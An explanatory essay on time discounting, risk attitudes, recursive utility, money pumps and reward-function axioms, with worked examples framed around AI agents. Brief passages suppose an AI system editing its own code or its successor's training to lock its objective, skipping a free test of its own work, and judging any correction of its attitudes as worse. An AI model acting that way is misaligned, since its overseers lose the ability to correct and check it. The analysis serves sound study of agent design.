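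Suppose a user with η = 2 and δ = 0 expects her consumption to grow by 5%. The rule gives a rate of 10%. By the exact calculation, $110 next year is worth $99.77 to her today, so she narrowly prefers $100 now. If she instead expects her consumption to fall by 5%, the $110 is worth $121.88 to her today, and she waits. An assistant that inferred impatience from her first choice and applied it in a bad year would get her second choice wrong.

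Uncertainty about growth matters too. Suppose the same user thinks her consumption is equally likely to rise by 15% or fall by 5%, which still averages 5% growth. A dollar is worth much more to her if her consumption falls, which raises the average value of the $110 to $102.53, so she waits for it. Only the spread of possible growth has changed, since her expected growth and pure time preference are the same as before.

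### Survival and hazard rates

A delayed reward may also never arrive, because the user dies, the payer goes bankrupt or an operator shuts the system down. The hazard rate, λ, is the rate at which such things happen to an agent that has escaped them so far. If it is constant and known, the chance of lasting until time t is

s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, where γ = e^(−λ)

So an agent with no impatience still discounts exponentially if it multiplies each reward by its chance of collecting it. A hazard of about 1% a day corresponds to a daily discount factor of 0.99.

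*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) derives the exponential form for a risk-neutral recipient. A 90% chance of collecting $110 is worth $99 to a risk-neutral assistant, but about $89 to one with square-root utility and no other money. An agent's apparent impatience about dollars can therefore depend on its risk attitude, even when delay matters only because the money might be lost during the wait.

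*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account explains discounting entirely by the probability of getting the reward, which leaves no room for a dislike of waiting. The two causes can be hard to tell apart from an agent's behavior, though. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learning agent's policies have the same values whether its designers build in a hazard or the matching discount function. A designer who does both counts the hazard twice. For instance, if a system already predicts the chance that a client will cancel, lowering γ to allow for cancellations makes it too impatient.

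### Unknown hazards and the hyperbolic reversal

An agent seldom knows its hazard rate exactly. Sozou asked what happens if the rate is constant but unknown. The agent must then average the survival curve e^(−λt) over all the rates it considers possible. If its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones, the average is

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

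This is hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. According to Fedus and colleagues, many experiments have found this pattern in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference when both options move further away. With k = 0.2 per day:

| Choice | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |
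| $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |

The agent takes the $100 in the near choice and the $110 in the distant one. An exponential discounter can't do this, because the extra day multiplies the $110 by the same γ in both choices.

Whether the agent actually reverses its choice depends on why it discounts. Suppose it chooses the $110 on day 31 and then reaches day 30 with both offers still open. If it has a fixed taste for the curve 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t always measured from the present day, the $110 is now worth about $91.70 and it switches to the $100. But if it discounts because of an unknown hazard, 30 days without mishap are evidence that the hazard is low. Its estimate of the hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.03 per day. The chance of lasting one more day is 7/7.2, so the $110 is worth about $107 and the agent keeps its original choice.

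*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) makes this objection to Sozou's model as an account of why people change their minds. In its example, most people in February would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to postpone it. Sozou's model predicts that they would become more determined to do it on time. The model does explain why people give different answers to separate questions about the near and distant future.

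Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which the uncertainty is about when a reward will come. A blackbird has to choose between watching a raspberry bush and watching a blackberry bush that has a bigger reward but will probably ripen later. Either might ripen early, and the bird at first watches the blackberries, partly in the hope that they will. As days pass without ripe fruit, early ripening becomes less likely, which reduces the value of watching the blackberries more because their reward is bigger. Eventually the bird does better by switching to the raspberries, which is a sensible response to what it has learned. People whose changes of mind have no such justification sometimes bind themselves in advance, for example with savings accounts that they can't open before Christmas.

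An engineer who copies a hyperbolic curve from human data into an objective therefore has to decide what the curve represents. If it represents a hazard, the system should update its estimate of that hazard as time passes. If the engineer encodes the curve as a fixed preference, the system will abandon its own plans.

### A future without end

A discount factor of 1 works well for a task that finishes, but over an endless future the total value is usually infinite. One unit of value a day forever and two units a day forever both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to rank them. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* discusses Koopmans's work on economic growth and reports his conclusion that there may be no utility function to maximise over an endless horizon without a positive discount rate.

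There may also be no best plan. An assistant might manage a fund that grows by 5% a year, for a user who values every dollar equally. If the assistant doesn't discount and has no final date, it always gains by waiting another year to spend, so it never spends. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* contains a similar case, in which further delaying the benefits of an initial sacrifice always increases utility.

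One remedy is to compare running totals and prefer the stream whose total eventually stays higher. This ranks two units a day above one unit a day. It cannot rank the streams 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, because which total is higher alternates forever. Hyperbolic discounting also fails, because its weights 1/(1 + kt) shrink so slowly that a steady daily payment still has infinite value.

Koopmans (1960) goes further in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showing that a few simple postulates about endless streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The stream 2, 1, 1, 1, … illustrates why. An agent without impatience should prefer it to 1, 1, 1, …, since the first day is better and the rest are the same. But a stream that pays 1.001 forever makes up the difference within 1,000 days and then moves ahead without limit, and any constant stream above 1 eventually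 does the same. So for this agent, no constant stream is exactly as good as 2, 1, 1, 1, …. Bleichrodt et al. require such an equivalent to exist, and also require that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences.

HET Website interprets these conditions ethically. If a planner counts every generation equally, an endless line of descendants outweighs any single generation, so she could justify ruining people alive today for tiny gains that go on forever. If she discounts, every generation counts, but later ones count less. Someone who thinks dates have no moral importance can reply that Koopmans's conditions already limit how much the remote future may matter, so it is unsurprising that they imply impatience. The argument also does not apply to a system with a fixed end date, which can set γ to 1 and still get finite sums.

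### One curve for two attitudes

The discounted-utility model describes streams of outcomes that are certain. Economists usually add risk by taking the expected value of discounted utility, which gives the standard model in economics, discounted expected utility. In this model, γ is a separate parameter for delay, but the curvature of u determines both the agent's attitude to risk and how strongly it prefers to smooth outcomes over time.

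Suppose a user spends each payment on the day it arrives, and her assistant applies square-root utility to each day's spending and doesn't discount. It values $100 on the first day and nothing on the second at √100 + √0 = 10, the same as $25 on each day, which is √25 + √25. So it would accept half as much money in total to have the same amount on both days. It also values a coin flip for $100 at a sure $25. Both figures are $25 because both calculations use the same utility function, the first adding over two dates and the second averaging over two equally likely results. A designer who makes the assistant more willing to gamble therefore also makes it less concerned to keep the user's spending steady.

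Economists describe an agent's willingness to move spending between dates by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which is high if the agent readily accepts uneven spending in return for a larger total. They describe its risk attitude by relative risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth. For the utility function in the Ramsey rule, relative risk aversion is η and the EIS is 1/η, so setting either one fixes the other. *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) gives this link as the motive for developing alternatives to the model.

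The two theorems do not require the link. Koopmans's axioms yield a scale for u from sure streams alone, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's yield one from gambles. An agent can satisfy both sets of axioms and have scales with different curvatures. Koopmans's scale therefore offers sceptics of Bernoulli's hypothesis a way to measure value without gambles. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a dislike of uneven spending is no better a guide to how much good the money does than attitudes to gambles are.

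A pair of gambles shows what the standard model leaves out. In both, a coin determines a user's payments on two days:

- The all-or-nothing gamble gives (100, 100) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.
- The one-payment gamble gives (100, 0) on heads and (0, 100) on tails.

Many people would prefer the one-payment gamble, which removes any chance of ending up with nothing. But on each day taken separately, both gambles offer an even chance of $100. A model that adds up a term for each day therefore gives both the same expected utility,

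½(1 + γ)[u(100) + u(0)]

and the agent is indifferent whatever its u and γ. Extreme risk aversion makes no difference.

*Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* (Van den Heuvel, 2008) discusses gambles of this kind, following a 1975 definition by Richard. A consumer who always prefers the one-payment version is temporally risk-averse. Van den Heuvel writes that she wants to avoid "a lifetime of misery", and he sees no compelling reason, apart from mathematical convenience, to assume that consumers are indifferent.

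### Separating risk from spreading over time

If outcomes are whole histories, expected utility can accommodate this preference. Van den Heuvel first combines the spending at all dates into a single lifetime figure, and then applies a separate curve for risk to that figure. As a simple case, let the lifetime figure be total dollars and let the risk curve be the square root:

U = √(c₀ + c₁)

An agent with this utility doesn't mind how its dollars are spread, so it finds (100, 0) as good as (50, 50). It values the one-payment gamble at a total of $100, because it gets $100 however the coin lands. But it is still cautious about the total, so it values the all-or-nothing gamble at only $50.

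The drawback of this approach is that the past affects present choices. On the second day, the agent values a new coin flip for $100 at about $46 if it received $100 the day before, and at $25 if it received nothing. An agent that ignored its past spending would no longer follow its own plans. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin also objected that, with a discount factor below 1 and no growth, the distant past affects such an agent more than the recent past does. Van den Heuvel accepts this but shows that it doesn't happen under the conditions he studies.

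David Kreps and Evan Porteus had found a way to leave the past out in 1978, and Epstein and Zin developed the best-known version in 1989. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes the Kreps–Porteus rule in this form:

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + γφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)])

The agent works backwards from the last date. At each earlier date, it replaces the possible values of its future, Vₜ₊₁, with their certainty equivalent, which it finds by applying φ, averaging, and then applying the inverse of φ. It discounts the result and adds the value of its present spending, u. The curve φ governs the agent's attitude to risk, u governs how it spreads spending over time, and γ governs how much it discounts delay. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to discounted expected utility.

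Epstein–Zin preferences use power functions for u and φ, so that one number sets the EIS and another sets relative risk aversion. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives an equivalent formula:

Uₜ = [(1 − β)Cₜʳ + β(E[Uₜ₊₁ˢ])^(r/s)]^(1/r)

Here C is consumption, β is the discount factor, the EIS is 1/(1 − r), and relative risk aversion is 1 − s. When r = s, relative risk aversion is the inverse of the EIS and the agent again maximises discounted expected utility.

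A drawback of these preferences is that the agent cares when it learns the result of a gamble, even if it can't act on the information, though *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) presents this sensitivity as part of the purpose of its criterion. Suppose an assistant has a straight-line u, a square-root φ and no discounting. Its user will certainly receive $100 tomorrow, and a coin flip will decide whether she receives another $100 the day after. If the coin is flipped on the last day, the assistant values the flip at $25 and the whole prospect at $125. If the coin is flipped before tomorrow's payment, the assistant faces an even chance of $200 or $100 in total, which it values at about $146. The φ curve is less steep at those higher sums, so the same uncertainty reduces the assistant's valuation by less.

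This assistant would give up $20 of tomorrow's payment to have the coin flipped early, although neither it nor the user could act on the result. A person might pay to end an anxious wait, but it is more doubtful whether an AI system should spend its user's money on news that neither of them can use. The behaviour would also be a side effect of settings that the designer chose for other reasons. In the Epstein–Zin formula, an agent prefers early news whenever its relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its EIS.

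A preference for early news can also conflict with a preference for avoiding correlated gambles. Stanca compares a single coin flip that determines all future consumption with a separate flip for each period. The single flip gives all the news at once, but good periods can't make up for bad ones. With payments of $100 or nothing on each of two days, the assistant just described values the single flip at $50 and the separate flips at about $65. Stanca shows that Epstein–Zin agents who prefer early news also prefer the separate flips.

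The formula uses only two numbers to represent attitudes to three things, which are risk, how outcomes are spread over time, and when news arrives. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) criticise financial economists for choosing the two numbers without checking how much their model investors would pay for early news. Stanca finds a related problem, which is that under standard settings investors would give up an unreasonably large share of their wealth to remove the persistence of economic shocks.

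*Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2019) claims that no existing model has all three properties in its title. It studies a model that gives up time consistency, which means that an agent still wants to carry out the plan it earlier judged best. The agent replaces the uncertain spending at each date with its certainty equivalent, then adds up the discounted values of those sure amounts. Its attitudes to risk and delay can be set separately, and it does not care when news arrives.

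Such an agent can abandon its plans, however. Suppose that on tails a user receives $100 tomorrow, and on heads she can choose between $100 tomorrow and $110 the day after. Her assistant uses a square root for risk and a straight line for spreading money over time, and doesn't discount. Before the flip, it plans to take the $100 on heads, because this guarantees her $100 tomorrow, whereas planning to take the $110 would leave her with an uncertain payment on each day, worth only $52.50 in total. After heads, no uncertainty remains, so the assistant switches to the larger payment of $110. Kubler and his co-authors prove that such an agent keeps to its plans in some investment problems, for example when asset returns are independent over time and both curves are power functions.

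Van den Heuvel's utility is a partial exception to their claim. An agent with this utility keeps to its plans and is indifferent to when news arrives. Its attitudes to risk and to spreading are separate to some degree, though its caution about a gamble on a single day still depends on both curves. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) calls it well understood that the two attitudes can be separated only if the timing of news matters. Van den Heuvel's example suggests that this holds only for agents that disregard the past. An AI system that keeps a record of what its user has already received could apply his formula, but it would then give different advice to two users with the same prospects and different histories.

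## Do consistency requirements leave only one acceptable attitude?

The assistant that planned to take $100 did no harm by switching to $110 after the coin landed heads. But someone who knew in advance that it would switch might be able to charge it for doing so. Many economists and philosophers take this vulnerability as a sign that the attitude behind it is defective. If they are right, a capable planner would either lose resources or revise itself until it maximised expected utility and discounted at a constant rate. Its designer would then have fewer attitudes to choose from.

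### A money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a candidate for a university post who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

This simple version works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Gustafsson thinks a convincing money pump must let the agent know every offer in advance, since losing to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that the agent is irrational. His own examples therefore target agents that predict their later choices and take them into account.

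One of them works against violations of the independence axiom. The risk-weighted agent that made Allais's choices can serve as the victim. It gives $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and squares probabilities. Suppose that it holds the sure million in Allais's lottery of 100 tickets, and that it knows an exploiter will make these offers:

1. Before the draw, he offers to replace the million with a sure $995,000 and then leave the agent alone.
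2. If the agent refuses, he draws a ticket and reveals only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, he offers to replace the million with a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11.

The agent reasons backwards from the second offer. The gamble there has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million, so it scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The million scores 1, so the agent would accept the gamble. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing Allais's mixed gamble, which scores 0.9901. If utility is proportional to money up to a million, $995,000 scores 0.995, so the agent accepts the first offer. It pays $5,000 without the exploiter having to make the second offer, although it could have kept the whole million by refusing both.

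An agent might make Allais's choices and still prefer the million to the 10/11 gamble. This pump fails against that agent, but Gustafsson has another. A coin toss gives the agent either an 11% chance of $1 million (heads) or the mixed gamble (tails). After the toss, it will pay $2 to swap the 11% chance for a 10% chance of $5 million, or the mixed gamble for the sure million, because it prefers those options. But before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. If the exploiter offers at that point to cancel the later swaps for $1, an agent that looks ahead will pay the $1 to avoid paying $2.

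### Ways to avoid the pump

Both pumps assume that the agent ignores options it can no longer reach, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. In the 1980s Peter Hammond showed that an agent must maximise expected utility if it obeys this principle and also carries out the plans it judged best. His result assumes that only the final probabilities of outcomes matter, not when the agent learns them. Someone who wants to keep a different attitude to risk therefore has to give up one of these conditions.

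Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and sticks to it even if it would otherwise prefer to deviate. A resolute agent plans to refuse both offers and keeps its million. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers the gamble when the second offer arrives, it acts against its own preference by refusing. If the plan has changed its preference, the agent has escaped only by abandoning the attitude that made it vulnerable, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the money-pump argument. If the plan makes the agent unable to accept the second offer, then the agent had an extra option at the start, binding itself, and the exploiter can design a case where binding is impossible or too expensive.

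Gustafsson also finds it implausible that adopting a plan could remove a person's ability to depart from it. This objection is weaker for software, since a program can compute its whole policy once and then execute it without reevaluating it. But the objection still applies to a system that replans as it learns.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability itself, which he calls consequentialism (a term with a different meaning in ethics). On his view, a risk an agent has run still matters after it has failed to materialise. When the exploiter announces that the ticket is among the first eleven, the agent still counts the other 89 tickets it might have drawn. It compares 0.9901 with 1, as it did before the draw, and refuses the gamble.

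In Machina's best-known example, adapted from Peter Diamond, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it but prefers to decide by tossing a coin. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat and would not toss again, so it seems to matter to the mother that the other child had a chance. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. He argues that an agent that cares about lost chances for their own sake is giving weight to a sunk cost.

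An engineer who adopted Machina's approach would also have to decide how far back the system's record of past risks goes. The system refuses the second offer if the record starts before the draw but accepts it if the record starts after the announcement, so restarting the system in between would change its choice.

The remaining approach is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. The pumped agent was already doing this when it paid $5,000 to keep a choice away from its later self. The same reasoning can lead it to refuse free information. Suppose it can choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble either now or after learning, for free, whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it chooses now, it takes the million and scores 1. If it waits, it will take the gamble whenever the ticket is among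 the eleven, so waiting scores 0.9901. The agent would therefore give up as much as $9,900 to avoid being told.

An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information, as long as the information has no other effects, because it can always ignore what it learns. A risk-weighted agent can justify refusing by its own standards, since the information would lead it to a plan it now likes less. But this could be a serious problem in an AI system, which might skip a free test of its own work because it foresees how it would respond to the result.

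### Why only a constant rate keeps plans stable

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked the corresponding question about delay. Will a person who is free to reconsider her plan keep to it, if everything turns out as she expected? He supposed that the weight λ of a future result depends on its distance from the present, and proved that she will always keep to her plan only if

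λ(t) = kᵗ

for some constant k, so that she discounts exponentially.

Koopmans's stationarity axiom, which concerns choices an agent makes at a single time, leads to the same equation. Strotz compared an agent's earlier and later judgments. Suppose that on Monday, a user's assistant uses the ratio λ(3)/λ(2) to divide her money between Wednesday and Thursday. On Tuesday the ratio for the same two days is λ(2)/λ(1), and on Wednesday it is λ(1)/λ(0). The assistant will confirm Monday's plan on both later days, whatever the sums involved, only if all three ratios have the same value, k.

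The theorem also allows some dates to matter in themselves. Strotz might put extra weight on drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight does not change as the day approaches.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to artificial agents whose weights may change with age. They proved that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, at each age, its weights for the remaining dates are proportional to its original weights for those dates. Exponential discounting satisfies this condition. So does a fixed lifetime, in which the agent values all rewards equally up to a set date and ignores later ones.

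Even a hyperbolic discount curve satisfies the consistency requirement if the engineer measures time from a fixed date. Suppose an agent discounts by 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is the number of days since it was switched on. It prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, and it still does when day 30 comes because its weights for those days haven't changed. However, the agent becomes more patient as it gets older, and a copy switched on later would weigh the same two days differently.

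A discount curve that moves along with the present can make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example of an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can wait, or collect a reward and finish. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent waits, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it sees 3/4 ahead and waits again. It waits forever and earns nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

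Designers use moving horizons of this kind, for example in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the problem by giving its agents a fixed lifetime. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in an exponential curve, do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, cannot exceed a limit that depends on how much the weights shift from step to step.

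### Paying to bind a later self

An agent with a moving hyperbolic curve is easy to exploit if it doesn't foresee its own changes of mind. Suppose its curve is 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is the number of days from the present. Today it prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, but on day 30 it prefers the $100. If it starts with a claim to the $100, it will pay 50 cents today to exchange it for the $110 claim, then pay $8 on day 30 to change back. It has then spent $8.50 and has the $100 it started with.

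A sophisticated agent foresees the second exchange and refuses the first. But it also has a reason to restrict its future choices. If it can make the exchange irreversibly today, it will pay up to 99 cents to do so, because it now values the later claim that much more than the earlier one. Its later self would pay up to $8.33 to undo the exchange. Strotz called restricting one's future choices in this way precommitment. He practised it himself by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest.

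A person can bind her later self with a contract or a locked account. An AI system that could edit its own code, or influence how its successor is trained, could also do this by changing its objective. It could fix the discount curve to today's date instead of letting it move forward with time, so that all its later selves act on today's weights. An engineer who copies a human discount curve into an objective may therefore give the system a reason to alter that objective, even if the objective has no other flaw. This reason is not always decisive. Strotz thought people bind themselves less often than his theory might suggest because the future is uncertain and they value keeping their options open, and an AI system could have the same motive.

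If the agent cannot bind itself, it can still plan around its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter treat them as separate players in a game, each choosing one action by its own weights. They proved that such a game always has a stable solution, a policy where no self gains by deviating alone. The waiting example has two such solutions: either every odd-numbered self would collect the reward, or every even-numbered self would. The first self prefers the even-numbered solution, which yields 2/3 at the second step, much better than waiting forever. But in general the selves may have no agreed way to choose between solutions that yield different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

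### Long runs and many copies

Expected utility maximisers with a constant discount rate avoid all these problems, but they can be risk-averse, and there are further arguments against risk aversion itself. A cautious agent might refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. But a hundred independent bets of this kind yield $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. An agent that expects to face the choice a hundred times may prefer accepting every bet to refusing every bet, which gives it a reason to start acting as if it were risk-neutral. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites work by Johanna Thoma, Hayden Wilkinson and H. Orri Stefánsson when discussing this long-run argument.

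With utility proportional to dollars and squared probabilities, the risk-weighted agent values one bet at −$25 and a package of two at −$12.50, so it would refuse either. It values a package of three at about +$9 and a package of a hundred at about +$4,150. If the hundred bets arrive one at a time and the agent looks only ahead, it will refuse the last one, which is then an isolated bet worth −$25. For the same reason, it will refuse the one before, and so on back to the first. It ends up with nothing, though it would have paid up to about $4,150 to bind itself to accepting all hundred.

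*Risk-Averse AIs* credits Wilkinson with the many-copies argument, in which a hundred copies of an agent each face one bet. This case is realistic for AI because developers run many instances of the same model at once. If every copy cares about the copies' combined money, each prefers that all of them accept. A risk-weighted copy gains about $46 by accepting if it expects the other 99 to accept, but loses $25 if it expects them to refuse. So the copies have a reason to coordinate on accepting, either by communicating or because each reasons that the others will decide as it does. The argument doesn't apply if each instance cares only about its own money, a possibility the Forethought paper leaves open.

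Neither argument affects an agent with constant absolute risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a bet X for such an agent is

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

For two independent bets, the average of e^(−α(X+Y)) is the average of e^(−αX) times the average of e^(−αY). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y)

With α = 0.01, the average for the bet above is half of e⁻² + e¹, or about 1.427, and the certainty equivalent is about −$35.50. Ten bets are worth about −$355 and a hundred about −$3,554. A CARA agent that refuses one bet refuses any number of them, and one with α below about 0.0048 accepts one bet and would also accept a hundred.

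Adding the copies' bets together also leaves each copy's choice unchanged, because a CARA agent's preferences don't depend on independent background risks. The copy loses $35.50 by accepting, whatever the other 99 do. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, only CARA and risk-neutral agents have preferences that are unaffected by such risks.

These sums assume that the bets are independent, but instances of one model may often bet on related things. If ten copies bet on the same side of the same toss, the total is worth about −$931 to a CARA agent, compared with −$355 for ten independent bets. If two copies take opposite sides, one wins $200 and the other loses $100, so the pair is sure to gain $100. The copies would then have a good reason to accept together bets that each would refuse alone, but they would be hedging, with the same attitude to risk as before.

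### How much remains open

*Risk-Averse AIs* concludes that CARA preferences seem stable under reflection, since none of the usual arguments gives an AI a reason to abandon them. It adds that real systems could only approximate such preferences, and that the approximations might be exploitable. Yet an agent that pays $3,554 to avoid a hundred bets with almost no chance of an overall loss is hardly sensible by ordinary standards. An agent with an α of 0.000001 passes the same tests and accepts all the bets, and so does a risk-neutral or even a risk-seeking agent. Similarly, neither Strotz's theorem nor Koopmans's axioms fix the discount rate.

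Consistency therefore restricts the form of an attitude much more than its degree. A system that ignores lost options and carries out its plans should average some utility over outcomes, and the relative weights it gives to future dates should not change as time passes. Even the form can vary somewhat, however. Kreps–Porteus agents also ignore lost options and carry out their plans, but Hammond's conclusion does not apply to them because they care about when they learn the outcome.

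Absolute priorities are another partial exception. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. It involves an agent that will pay a fixed fee to remove a chance of disaster, however small the chance is, so the agent gets very little for its fee, but not nothing. Gustafsson mentions a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes and satisfies the other three axioms. An agent that follows this rule cannot be pumped into a sure loss. A designer who wants a system never to trade a risk of killing someone against money will have to answer the objection that this is fanatical, but she need not fear that an exploiter will take all the system's money.

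A designer also cannot expect a consistent system to correct a badly chosen degree of risk aversion or patience. An agent with α = 0.01 judges any proposed change to its attitude by its current utility function, and by that standard a less risk-averse successor would make worse choices.

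## What does a reward function assume about risk and delay?

A designer can consistently choose among many degrees of caution and patience, but she has to express her choice in a form that a learning system can use. In reinforcement learning, this is usually a reward function, which gives the agent a single number at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be described as getting the highest possible total reward on average. Whether that is true depends on which attitudes to risk and delay a goal may contain.

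### The axioms behind a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals the hypothesis covers. It represents a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the history's utility. These rewards would sum to the utility gained over the history, but each might depend on everything that came before. Engineers normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

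For that, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two futures, A and B. Putting t in front of both futures must multiply the strength of the agent's preference between them by some number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The number may depend on the step but not on the futures. Suppose that t is a day's wait with γ(t) = 0.9, that A pays $100 and that B pays nothing. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between these gambles:

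- a 10-in-19 chance of waiting a day and getting $100, and otherwise nothing at once
- a 10-in-19 chance of waiting a day and getting nothing, and otherwise $100 at once

If getting nothing later is no worse than getting nothing now, a 10-in-19 chance of the delayed $100 and a 9-in-19 chance of the immediate $100 are equally good. The discount factor is the ratio of the second probability to the first, 9/10.

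Bowling and his co-authors prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ(t) represent them through the rule

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. The preferences themselves determine γ(t). If it is 1 for every step, the agent maximises a plain total, and if it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts in the usual way.

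The axiom restricts attitudes to risk as well as delay. Suppose γ(t) is 1 and t is a payment of $60. A coin flip determines whether the agent gets future A, which pays a further $40, or future B, which pays nothing more. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between receiving the $60 before A and receiving it before B. But the total is $100 or nothing if the $60 comes before A, and $60 or $40 if it comes before B. A cautious agent would prefer the second arrangement and an agent that needs $100 would prefer the first, but no undiscounted Markov reward can represent either preference.

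### Discount factors that vary

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) earlier derived a similar rule from seven axioms. Its discount factor also depends on the state and action, but can exceed 1 for some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

The motivating example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. The designer assigns a utility of 100 to walking the low path forever, 50 to the high path and 0 to the middle one, and also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. No fixed discount factor below 1 fits all these utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes imply a value of −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses the designer's preference between the two.

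Economists who derived similar rules concluded that the discount factor can't exceed 1, because repeating the same step forever would otherwise give unbounded utility. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, and that an agent need not have preferences about impossible histories. A chess program, for example, doesn't have to evaluate a game in which White makes the same opening move again and again.

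He also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function makes the designer's favourite policy optimal. But that reward function may rank the other policies in the wrong order, which matters because a learning system in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating the reward hypothesis as a background assumption. A designer who writes a Markov reward forces her goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not she has considered them. One of these, completeness, rules out the view that happiness and justice can't be compared. The paper recommends that designers learn what they give up by writing a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

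They also say that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cite Allais's choices. Independence does rule out goals like Allais's, but many cautious agents satisfy it and fail the fifth axiom instead. For example, suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its total money. If it has already received $60, a further $40 adds only 36% as much utility as it would have without the earlier payment, while a further $100 adds 49% as much, so no single γ(t) fits both cases.

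### A target that no additive reward can express

Suppose that a trading agent's aim is to maximise its chance of finishing with at least $100. In the first round, luck gives it either $60 or $90, with equal probability. In the second and last round, it can take a sure $10 or an even chance of $40. The engineer's description of the state includes the round but not the agent's earnings, so the agent is in the same state either way. Its chances of reaching the target are:

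| Earnings so far | If it takes the sure $10 | If it gambles for $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0% | 50% |
| $90 | 100% | 50% |

The agent should gamble at $60 and take the sure option at $90, which gives it a 75% chance of success overall. A Markov reward can't produce this policy. Each option has one average reward, and past earnings add the same amount to both totals, so they can't change which option ranks higher. At one point per dollar, the gamble averages 20 points and the sure option 10, so the agent always gambles. If the designer changes the points until the sure option ranks higher, the agent always takes it. Either way it succeeds half the time, as it does if the averages are equal and it chooses at random.

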